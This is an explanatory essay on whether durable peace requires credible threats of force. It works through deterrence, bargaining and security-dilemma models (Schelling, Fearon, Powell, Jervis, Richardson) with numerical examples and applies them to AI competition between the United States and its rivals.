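# Whether Lasting Peace Requires a Credible Threat of Force, and What That Means for AI Competition Between States

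## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Many soldiers, politicians and scholars have held that peace lasts only where someone has the power to punish aggression and clearly intends to use it. Vegetius, a Roman writer of the fourth or fifth century, advised that whoever desires peace should prepare for war. The better-known Latin phrase, *si vis pacem, para bellum*, is a later rewording. George Washington told Congress in 1793 that a country wanting peace must make it known that it is always ready for war. Supporters of Neville Chamberlain campaigned in Britain under the slogan "peace through strength" from 1936, and as prime minister he used it in February 1939 to defend a large rearmament programme. Britain was at war with Germany by that September. In the United States, Harry Truman applied the phrase to the NATO alliance in 1951, Ronald Reagan ran on it in 1980, and every Republican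 Party platform since then has contained it.

American officials now apply similar thinking to artificial intelligence, though mostly in the language of dominance. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense) told senators that "Peace Through Strength" was part of his department's agenda, but he was speaking of defence in general. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, he called for "Military AI Dominance" and wrote of an "AI arms race". The strategy mentions deterrence once, as the aim of one of its seven projects, and never mentions peace. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for the country to move decisively to keep its technological advantage, and the government's AI web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance".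 In September Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon official for AI, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to a trade-press report, MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He was assuming that a country developing AI more slowly than its rival is like an unarmed state facing an armed one, which may be true but needs an argument.

### The vocabulary of threats

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. French nuclear missiles, for example, could destroy an invader's cities, though they could not hold its army at the border. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when Taiwan buys anti-ship missiles to sink a landing force before it reaches a beach.

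Compellence means using a threat to make another state do something or stop what it is already doing, rather than to prevent it from acting. In October 1962, for example, John F. Kennedy's government threatened force unless Moscow removed the missiles it had already placed in Cuba. Most strategists think compellence is harder than deterrence because the target has to back down publicly.

A threat is credible when the target's leaders believe that the threatener would carry it out, so a large arsenal does not guarantee credibility. During the Cold War the United States kept a few thousand soldiers in West Berlin. They could not have held the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed Americans, which made an American response more believable. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue for an American lead in AI but concede the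 same point about China: whether Washington's policies deter it depends on the calculations of the Chinese Communist Party.

Threats also need assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not be harmed anyway. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to give way. Kennedy gave such an assurance in 1962 when he pledged not to invade Cuba.

Rivals are at parity when their power is roughly equal, as with the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals of the 1970s. Preponderance is a clear superiority of one side, such as the United States has long had over Mexico. Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison because the power to punish an attacker depends mostly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. This capability usually rests on missile submarines, which could still retaliate if an enemy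 destroyed every base on land. Britain, for example, can threaten terrible retaliation even though it has far fewer warheads than Russia.

Preparing for war can also backfire. In a security dilemma, steps that a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Suppose one government builds a missile shield purely to protect its cities. Its neighbour's generals order more missiles because their existing ones might no longer get through. If they expect to fall hopelessly behind, they may press for preventive war, a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Both governments might prefer a deal in which the stronger one promises restraint. The deal can still fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break the deal and the other side knows this.

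### What counts as peace

Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, reports that international relations scholars generally define war as large-scale organized violence between politically defined groups. Peace is harder to define. The political scientist Paul Diehl (2016), in *Thinking about Peace*, objects to treating it as simply the absence of fighting. American and North Korean forces have had no sustained military engagement since 1953, but he thinks it absurd to call relations between the two countries peaceful for that reason. With Gary Goertz and Alexandru Balas, he developed a five-level scale for relations between pairs of states, building on an earlier scale by Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2008) in *The Peace Scale*.

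| Level | What relations look like | Pair given by Diehl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe rivalry | Constant high hostility, though war itself may be infrequent | India and Pakistan |
| Lesser rivalry | Strong enmity; armed clashes rarer and sometimes indirect | United States and Russia, as of 2016 |
| Negative peace | Neither enemies nor close friends | Egypt and Israel after the Camp David accords |
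| Warm peace | Similar foreign policies and dense ties across the border, without institutions for joint decisions | United States and United Kingdom |
| Security community | War is unthinkable; shared institutions and often a shared identity | Many pairs within the European Union |

A pair of states is classified by its diplomacy, communication, economic integration and war plans, as well as by any fighting. Although Greece and Turkey both belong to NATO, Diehl classes them as rivals because of their armed confrontations over Cyprus and the Aegean Sea. Improving relations may not last. In 2016 Diehl saw the first steps toward a deeper peace between China and Taiwan in their growing trade and a meeting of their leaders, but ten years later Dodge and Hochberg describe Beijing as planning an invasion of the island. The longer-term trend is more encouraging, as Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021),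 in *Peace data*, find fewer rivalries and more security communities over time in revised data for 1900 to 2015.

From here on, durable peace means peace that outlasts crises and changes of leader. In its strongest form, neither side plans for war against the other. The result of any test depends partly on how strict a standard of peace it uses. Threats are easy to find between states at negative peace, such as Egypt and Israel, which both still keep large armies. Members of a security community hardly threaten one another at all, so counting only those pairs as truly peaceful biases the test against the Roman maxim.

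### Four versions of the claim

"Peace requires a credible threat of force" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

Some people mean that a credible threat is sufficient to prevent an attack. A single attack despite a credible threat would refute this, but it is hard to get agreement that the threat was credible. Britain promised in March 1939 to defend Poland, and Germany invaded that September. A defender of the claim can reply that Hitler doubted the promise. He may have, but if the only evidence of his doubt is the attack, the claim becomes true by definition. A fair test has to judge credibility from evidence other than the outcome, such as what the attacker's leaders told each other in private or whether the threatener had acted on such threats before.

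A different version of the claim is that threats are necessary, so peace without them will eventually fail. A single durable peace without threats would refute the strict form of this version. The United States and Canada seem to be an example. Defenders of the claim usually reply that American power is always in the background, but that explains at most why Canada does not attack. Canada has no comparable power, so something other than a Canadian threat must explain American restraint. Defenders have a better reply when a pair of states has an outside protector. France and Germany stopped preparing for war against each other while American troops stood guard in Europe, so defenders can argue that the threat that kept the peace came from outside the pair. The best counterexample would therefore be two states at peace with no threats between them and no outside power holding them together.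 A looser form of the claim is that peace *usually* needs threats. One exception would not refute it, but a large group of pairs that do without threats and fight no more often than other pairs would be evidence against it.

The version of the claim that matters most in arguments about AI is that peace is safer when one side is clearly stronger than when rivals are evenly matched. No single case can settle this comparison. The claim fails if evenly matched pairs of states go to war no more often than otherwise similar lopsided pairs. The count must include wars that the stronger state starts. The historian Andrew Bacevich has warned that faith in military power breeds the temptation to use it, and counting only attacks on the stronger state would miss those wars. The count should also cover the period in which one side is pulling ahead, because its rival might start a preventive war then,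 even if clear superiority keeps the peace once established.

Finally, threats may be needed only until relations change and something else keeps the peace. A pair of enemies who became friends with no threat keeping them apart in the meantime would count against this version, because their case would show that threats were dispensable from the start. So would a pair of apparent friends who went back to planning for war once the threats lapsed, which would suggest that the threats had been keeping the peace all along. Diehl leans toward something like this version. He allows that an end to the fighting may be a precondition for deeper peace, but argues that the military means used to stop a war are the wrong tools for building trust afterwards, and that outsiders cannot impose a positive peace on parties who do not want one. He offers this as a judgement about policy and does not test it.

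People confuse these versions, but whether threats can keep peace, whether superiority does it better than parity, and whether peace is possible with neither are separate questions. A common argument credits nuclear deterrence for the fact that the Cold War superpowers never fought each other directly, and concludes that the United States must stay ahead of China. Even if deterrence deserves the credit, the conclusion does not follow, because the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal for the last two decades of the Cold War.

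### Three schools of thought

Scholars disagree about the answers partly because they disagree about what keeps the peace. Realists argue that because no authority stands above states, each government must rely on its own power, and peace lasts while the distribution of power makes war unattractive. They disagree over whether an even balance or a dominant state does this better. Liberals put more weight on trade, democratic government and international institutions, which give states more to lose from war and other ways to settle disputes. Constructivists argue that the meaning of power depends on identities and shared rules. Their standard example is that Americans fear a handful of North Korean warheads more than Britain's much larger arsenal.

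Realists tend to accept that threats are necessary. Liberals and constructivists mostly deny it, or accept only the temporary version. Flaherty reports in *New Book Moves Beyond Defining Peace as the Absence of War* that Goertz, Diehl and Balas, for example, attribute the growth of peace since 1945 to new norms against settling territorial disputes by force. A realist can answer that norms hold because strong states enforce them. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases in which the norm and the threat favor different actions, and such cases are uncommon.

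### Why AI is an awkward case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Whether and when either will exist is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that later estimates put the date much sooner and that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. President Trump has recently renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official government communications, according to Gingrich 360's *The Golden Age of Super Intelligence*, a partisan newsletter that supports him, so the phrase in an American document may mean only ordinary AI.

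A decisive strategic advantage is an extreme form of preponderance, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Rendall and colleagues describe how some analysts imagine advanced AI producing such a lead. It might locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would take away the rival's second-strike capability, so the leading state could threaten the rival without being threatened in return. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon erase any lead.

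Theories of deterrence developed around armies and warheads, and AI differs from both in ways that make the tests above harder to run. The same AI system has both civilian and military uses. Dodge and Hochberg observe that a single model can do a lawyer's paperwork, write a fraudster's emails and design a biologist's proteins in a single day, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of that part of the paper.) A government that expands its computing power to help its economy may therefore alarm its rivals as much as one that is arming, which makes the security dilemma particularly hard to resolve.

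Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI power like planes or missiles, and that existing methods of measuring what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore each conclude that they are ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win. Researchers also cannot compare parity with preponderance without knowing which one exists. The inputs to AI are easier to track than its capability. Even Dodge and Hochberg, who call meaningful verification almost impossible, want strict export controls on advanced chips, which work only if someone can tell where the chips go.

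Finally, private companies build most of the leading systems. Hegseth's strategy relies on hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment, and he wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, so the pace of the American military effort depends on company decisions. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg claim that this exceeds what states can achieve, which is hard to check because intelligence agencies do not publish how many flaws they find. Either way, a foreign government assessing American cyber power that spring had to assess a company's unreleased product and guess how far Washington could direct its use.

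## How threats and relative power could keep the peace

The theoretical case for threats starts with a government deciding whether to seize a border province from a neighbour. Suppose taking the province unopposed is worth 10 to the government, a war would leave it 15 worse off, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the neighbour fights with probability q, attacking is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 15 × q on average, or 10 − 25q. The government therefore expects to gain from attacking only if it thinks resistance is less than 40% likely.

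A threat can therefore deter without being certain, and the worse the war would be, the less certain the threat has to be. If the loss from war were 90 instead of 15, any chance of resistance above 10% would be enough to deter, which is one reason nuclear threats can work on a government that mostly doubts them. The loss from war already accounts for the chance of winning, so the formula covers deterrence by denial as well as deterrence by punishment.

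### Why threats need assurances

The calculation changes if doing nothing is also bad. Suppose the government values its present situation at −4, perhaps because it thinks its neighbour may attack first. Attacking is then better than doing nothing when 10 − 25q is greater than −4, or when q is below 0.56. The same 50% chance of resistance that deterred this government before no longer does.

A government that sees only a 27% chance of its neighbour starting the same war anyway values waiting at about −4. If it were sure of being attacked, waiting would be worth −15, and it would strike first if there were any chance of meeting no resistance.

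The economist Thomas Schelling made this point without algebra in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He wrote that the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice. In the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he wrote that the target has to know what the threatener wants and may also need to be assured of what the threatener does not want.

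Adding weapons can therefore weaken deterrence. If the neighbour buys missiles that raise the cost of war from 15 to 20 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 40% to 33%, and the challenger is easier to deter. But if the same missiles look like preparation for a first strike and lower the value of waiting to −4, the threshold rises to 47%, and the neighbour's threat has to be more convincing than it was before the purchase.

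Schelling thought assurances come more easily with deterrence than with compellence. With deterrence, each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots confirms the promise not to attack. A government that demands a retreat of one mile has to persuade the target that it will not then demand a second, and it usually has little evidence to offer except its record of keeping its word. It also has to set a deadline, because without one the target has no reason to move today.

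### Making a threat believable

The challenger estimates q by predicting what the defender would do if challenged, and at that point the defender might well prefer to give way. Schelling's remedy is for the defender to remove that choice in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy must expect it to fight. Chiang Kai-shek did much the same in the 1950s when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland that they could hardly have left under fire. Standing orders can also remove the choice. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any instruction to stop as false.

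Few governments can make retreat impossible, but they can make it more damaging to themselves. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between tying hands and sinking costs. A prime minister ties her hands by publicly promising to defend a province, because voters may punish her if she abandons it. She faces no such penalty if she keeps her word. Sinking costs means spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, whether or not a challenge comes.

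A government can show a rival how much it values a province by paying to send troops there. Suppose the deployment costs 10, and keeping the province is worth 30 to a determined government but only 5 to an indifferent one. Only the determined government would pay, so a rival that sees the troops arrive learns that it faces a determined government. The rival learns much less from a verbal warning, which an indifferent government could also issue for free.

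The two kinds of signal are hard to separate in practice. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a government pays for mobilisation whether or not it fights, but that the extra troops also improve its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. He objected that earlier work, including Fearon's, had considered only the financial cost and so dismissed mobilisation as a useful signal. Bluffing is still possible in his own model, although it does not occur in models where the signal is purely a sunk cost or purely a matter of tied hands. A rival that sees troops moving should therefore raise its estimate of q, but not to certainty.

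Forces stationed abroad, like the American garrison in West Berlin, combine several of these devices. Schelling thought that the city's clear boundary mattered as well as the soldiers. Soviet leaders could see exactly which line they must not cross, and the American commitment there had no loophole. The commitment to the eastern half of the city was vaguer, and when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, Western governments chose an interpretation of their obligations that did not require them to knock it down.

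None of this explains how a government can credibly threaten nuclear war, which would be a disaster for that government too. Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government can threaten to enter a confrontation that might get out of hand, instead of threatening to start a nuclear war deliberately.

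Some invented numbers show why this is easier to believe. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that if the Soviet Union took West Berlin, it would gain 10 and the United States would lose 30. A president who had to choose between losing 30 and losing 1,000 would give up the city. But resisting in a way that carries a 2% risk of nuclear war means an average loss of only 20, so a president might do it. The Soviet Union would face the same average loss, twice what it stands to gain, so its leaders do better to leave the city alone. This tactic depends on the defender caring more about the city than the attacker does. If the attacker cared more, it could use the same tactic.

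It is also a strange foundation for a durable peace, because the risk has to be real. If governments went through 35 separate crises, each with a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would pass 50%. Similarly, if both sides tie their hands, neither can back down, and they may end up in a war that both were trying to prevent by looking resolute. Schelling recommended these techniques but warned that some of them were quite dangerous.

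### Why allies are harder to protect

Hardly anyone doubts that a country will defend its own territory. Schelling remarked that no one seemed to question whether American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen wonder whether they would defend France. The difference is in how much the defender would lose by staying out. Suppose a protector would lose 8 if its ally were defeated and 15 if it went to war. The protector would rather stay out, and a challenger that knows this will put q near zero, however large the protector's army is.

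The protector can fix this by giving itself more to lose if it stands aside. If breaking a public promise would lose it another 10 in prestige and influence, its total loss from staying out is 18, and fighting becomes the better choice. Schelling read the 1955 congressional resolution on defending Formosa (Taiwan) this way. He thought Congress was mainly trying to create an obligation that Chinese and Soviet leaders would notice, rather than report an existing one. He added that such resolutions would lose their value if Congress passed one for every small territory.

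Allies can exploit a commitment once it exists. The United States had little wish to take risks for Quemoy, but Chiang's troops were stuck there, and their defeat would have been a disaster for his government, which the United States had promised to protect. Challengers can also take advantage of a commitment whose limits are unclear. Schelling compared them to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child dips his feet, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, never taking a step that seems worth a fight.

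Schelling thought deterrence depended on threats being interdependent. If the United States gave way in Berlin, he argued, Soviet leaders would stop believing its promises elsewhere. This is plausible, but he argued it from examples, and not all examples support it. Western governments did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian rising in 1956, and Moscow still did not take West Berlin. Nobody had promised to defend Hungary, but that does not show there was no commitment, since Schelling thought the United States was virtually committed to defending India in 1962 without a treaty. If observers only discover a commitment when someone tests it, it is a weak basis for deterrence.

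### Why a deal better than war should exist

The deterrence formula assumes that a challenger either attacks or does nothing, but governments can also bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) observed that war always destroys something, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. He asked why they fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. The winner of a war would take all of it, the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth an average of 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. Both states do better than they would by fighting if they agree on a split that gives the stronger state more than 50 but less than 70. At exactly 50 or 70, one state does equally well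 by fighting. In Fearon's notation, where p is the stronger state's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus the stronger state's costs to p plus the weaker state's costs.

The range of splits that both sides prefer to war is 20 wide because its width is the sum of their costs of fighting. Changing the odds moves the range but doesn't change its width. If the stronger state's chance of winning rose to 80%, it could insist on at least 70 and might get as much as 90. Higher costs widen the range. If war cost each side 25 and the odds were the original ones, both sides would prefer any split giving the stronger state between 35 and 85 to fighting. This is probably the best argument that terrible weapons help keep the peace, and it does not depend on either side being ahead.

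Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. The first is that each side has some true probability of winning, even if the governments disagree about it. The second is that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake. Fearon compared a leader who does to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until he loses his state, and thought Hitler might be an example. The third is that the prize is divisible. This looks like the weakest assumption, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon answered that states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Alaska, or link one dispute to another. He conceded that nationalism has made land harder to trade, but attributed this to domestic politics rather than to the nature of land.

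### Why governments fight anyway

One reason states miss the deal is that each knows things the other does not. In the example of the territory worth 100, suppose the stronger state cannot tell whether war would cost its rival 10 or 30. If it demands 70, the rival will accept in either case. If it demands 90, a rival facing costs of 30 will give in, because war is worth only 10 to it, but a rival facing costs of 10 will fight, and the stronger state will end up with 50. If the stronger state thinks there is a 75% chance that the rival's costs are high, demanding 90 is worth 80 on average, compared with a certain 70. So it demands 90 and runs a 25% risk of war, even though both states are rational and agree about who is stronger.

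A rival's statement that it will fight carries no information, because a rival that would suffer badly in a war would say the same to get better terms. Fearon found this problem in July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Actions are more convincing, but Fearon noted that the most informative ones are often those that create a real risk of war, such as mobilisation. Such signals can therefore increase the danger of war as well as reduce it.

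Secrets about military strength are even harder to deal with. If the weaker state privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning, it wants at least 60 of the 100. The stronger state still wants at least 50, so no split can satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a clearer idea of how much its army had improved, but it could not prove its strength to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

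If secret strength often caused wars, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon acknowledged that he knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that ordinary limits on human reasoning may explain more disagreements about relative strength than secrets do, which counts against relying on carefully calibrated displays of force.

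Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, a single failure or success of deterrence is weak evidence about whether the threat was reasonable.

Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, above all when one side is gaining power.

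### Parity or preponderance

The realist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) that wars occur because there is no authority above states to prevent them. Fearon objected that this explains why states can fight, but not why they choose to when war does both sides so much harm. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz added that states tend to balance against the strongest by arming or forming alliances. He thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several, but he did not claim that a balance prevents every war. Others have concluded more simply that parity keeps the peace because neither side can expect an easy victory.

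A. F. K. Organski argued nearly the opposite in *World Politics* (1958), the book that introduced power transition theory. He thought peace was safest when one state and its allies were clearly on top and content with the existing order, because weaker states would not dare to attack and the dominant state would not need to. The danger was greatest when a dissatisfied challenger approached parity. The historian Geoffrey Blainey offered a different reason to prefer a clear hierarchy. He argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and they have less to disagree about when one is obviously stronger.

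In the bargaining model, whether war is attractive to a state depends on how its odds of winning compare with what it already has. Both sides of this dispute tend to consider only the odds, but a weaker state will also settle for less. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this point during the 1990s and set it out in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). The table applies his reasoning to states A and B, with a prize of 100 and war costs of 10 each.

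| A's chance of winning | Current shares (A and B) | What war is worth (A and B) | Who would gain by fighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 and 50 | 40 and 40 | Neither |
| 50% | 80 and 20 | 40 and 40 | B |
| 80% | 80 and 20 | 70 and 10 | Neither |
| 80% | 50 and 50 | 70 and 10 | A |

Powell found that the risk of war grows with the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. Parity is therefore safe when the states share the benefits equally, and preponderance is safe when the stronger state already holds most of them. An unequal split under parity, or an equal split under preponderance, is dangerous because it leaves one state dissatisfied. That state does not have to go to war, because its rival can make concessions, but the rival may misjudge how much is needed and offer too little. When power and benefits match, neither state can credibly threaten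 to fight, so neither has to judge what concessions would prevent a war.

This helps explain Organski's emphasis on satisfaction, but it does not support a general rule that superiority keeps the peace. It also creates a measurement problem, because prestige and influence, unlike land, are not easy to divide into shares.

The result also depends partly on the rules of bargaining. In Powell's model, the status quo changes only if both sides agree or one goes to war. In Fearon's game, one state can seize whatever share it likes, and the other has to accept or fight. The algebra in his appendix implies that the risk of war is then the same over a wide range of odds. With a 50% chance of winning instead of 60%, the seizing state chooses between taking 60 safely and gambling on 80, and the gamble is worthwhile under the same condition as at 60%. The risk disappears only when the seizing state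 is overwhelmingly strong. At 90%, it can take all 100 and leave the weaker state with nothing, because even the tougher rival gains nothing by fighting.

### What the models imply about necessity

That last case shows that the Roman maxim is not quite right about what threats do. In Fearon's model, the state that gets 30 or more out of 100 gets it because it can fight. If it could not fight at all, it would lose the whole prize without a war. Strictly, then, the threat protects the state's share, and it protects the peace only if surrender does not count as peace. Most people who say that peace requires strength would reasonably not count surrender as peace, but they are then making a claim about acceptable terms as well as about war.

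The deterrence formula implies that a threat is necessary only if a state would gain more by seizing the province unopposed than by leaving it alone. This was true in the example, where the seizure was worth 10 and doing nothing was worth 0. If trade and friendly relations with the neighbour were worth 12, and a seizure would destroy them, the state would do better not to attack even with no chance of resistance. The relationship between the United States and Canada may be like this. Such relationships are consistent with the mathematics, but it doesn't show how common they are.

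Fearon's model leaves less room for peace of this kind, because it assumes that each side always wants more of the prize at the other's expense. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of its own wars. In practice, leaders may enjoy the gains of war while others bear the costs. Fearon thought such cases were very important, but he set them aside. These leaders can make a peaceful deal impossible. If the stronger state's leader expected a war to bring him a personal benefit of 15 and no costs, he would want at least 75 out of the 100, and the weaker state would rather fight than give him more than 70.

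Schelling and Fearon mostly take a government's preferences as given and ask how it will act on them. Deterring a government that values the status quo at −4 takes a strong threat, but no threat is needed if it values the status quo at 12. Their models do not explain how the first kind of government becomes the second, which is roughly what happened between France and Germany.

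## How arming for safety can cause arms races and war

A government that expects an attack is hard to deter, and it often expects one because of its rival's weapons. The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that it arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority, even if none of them wants to conquer another. The historian Herbert Butterfield had a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion.

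Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, was less pessimistic and asked what makes the problem better or worse. One factor is whether a means of defense can also be used to attack. A householder who puts bars on his windows doesn't threaten his neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

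### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Jervis used two simple games to separate fear from greed. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one of them chases a rabbit instead, the others get nothing. For states, hunting the stag means not arming, and chasing the rabbit means arming. In this table, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

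| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither would gain by arming if the other held back. A may still arm if it doubts that B will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better for A only if p is above 50%.

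Suppose that being caught unarmed would be a catastrophe for A, worth −5 instead of 1. A would then have to be more than 87.5% sure that B will stay unarmed before doing the same, even though A's aims have not changed. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because, as an island, it had time to react. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides, and its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in their internal affairs.

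In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to be the only one armed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Arming is now better for A whatever B does, since A gets 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't arm, and 2 instead of 1 if B does. B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither armed. Trust doesn't help in a single round, because a trusting rival is easier to exploit.

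Repeating the game can help states avoid an arms race. Suppose each state holds back until the other arms, and then arms for good. A state that arms first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it can't expect to gain overall if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. This kind of peace rests on a threat to arm rather than to attack. States in a stag hunt need no threat if they trust each other. Whether peace is possible without threats therefore depends partly on which game the states are playing.

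Governments do not always notice that mutual restraint is an option. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. He concluded that Britain should build.

Even the stag hunt is too optimistic in one way, because leaders who sincerely want to hold back from arming cannot bind their successors. A government that trusts its neighbour today may still arm against that neighbour's next leader.

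### When attack is easier than defence

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things, and the first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. This balance affects how much a state must spend to be safe. If fifty cents' worth of anti-tank missiles can stop a dollar's worth of tanks, a state can counter its neighbour's build-up while spending less. If attacking first brings an advantage, both sides also have a reason to attack early in a crisis.

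Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than the facts. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded European leaders that attack did, so before 1914 they recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and planned to strike before the enemy had mobilised. But machine guns and trenches favoured the defender. Jervis thought that leaders who knew this would have rushed to man their own trenches instead of invading, though he allowed that war might have broken out anyway.

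Jervis's second variable is whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A state that relies on forts can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, because forts cannot be used to invade. Most weapons are harder to classify. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to attack Israel in 1973. Jervis still thought that some distinctions were possible. He cited Sir John Simon, a British foreign secretary between the wars, who had argued that even when a boundary is imprecise, many cases fall clearly on one side or the other. The table shows how Jervis combined the two variables.

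| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm, and may strike, like aggressors | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can often be safe at the same time |
| **Forces can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

He thought Europe before 1914 came close to the worst of these worlds, and that most periods of history have resembled the one at the top right.

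Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels. No state can shield its cities from a large nuclear attack, so safety comes from second-strike capability. A missile shield undermines the other side's ability to retaliate, which is one reason why the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in 1972. Jervis considered missiles on submarines less alarming than missiles on land. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were no use for finding the other side's submarines, so each government could ignore how many the other built. (Later submarine missiles became much more accurate, which weakens the example.)

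Even so, Jervis warned that governments might keep racing because they thought other countries would see a larger arsenal as a sign of resolve. If one side believes that nuclear superiority matters, it may bargain harder, which makes superiority matter. He suggested that the weaker side should deny that the difference matters, because the stronger side would then have no reason to expect it to back down.

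AI may belong in the most dangerous category in the table, since the same system can serve an economy or an army. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could also favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons. Whether it would do so is disputed, but they add that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

### Richardson's arms race

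Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, wrote down the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. His main account of it, *Arms and Insecurity*, appeared in 1960, after his death. If x and y are the two states' levels of arms, they change over time like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The fatigue coefficients a and b measure how much the burden of a state's existing arms slows its further arming. The grievance terms g and h represent reasons to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons.

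If both fatigue coefficients are 1, both grievance terms are 10 and both reaction coefficients are 0.5, arms stop changing when each side has 20, because 0.5 × 20 + 10 − 20 = 0. Suppose both states start with no arms and adjust once a year, so that each one's new level is half the other's old level plus 10. Each has 10 after the first year, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75, getting closer to 20 every year.

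With reaction coefficients of 1.2, the same procedure gives each side 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7 in the first four years and about 260 after ten, and the race never settles. In general, a race settles if a × b is greater than k × l, which in this example means that each state answers an increase with a smaller one. Jervis reached the same conclusion without equations. When defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival did, and the rival's next response is smaller again.

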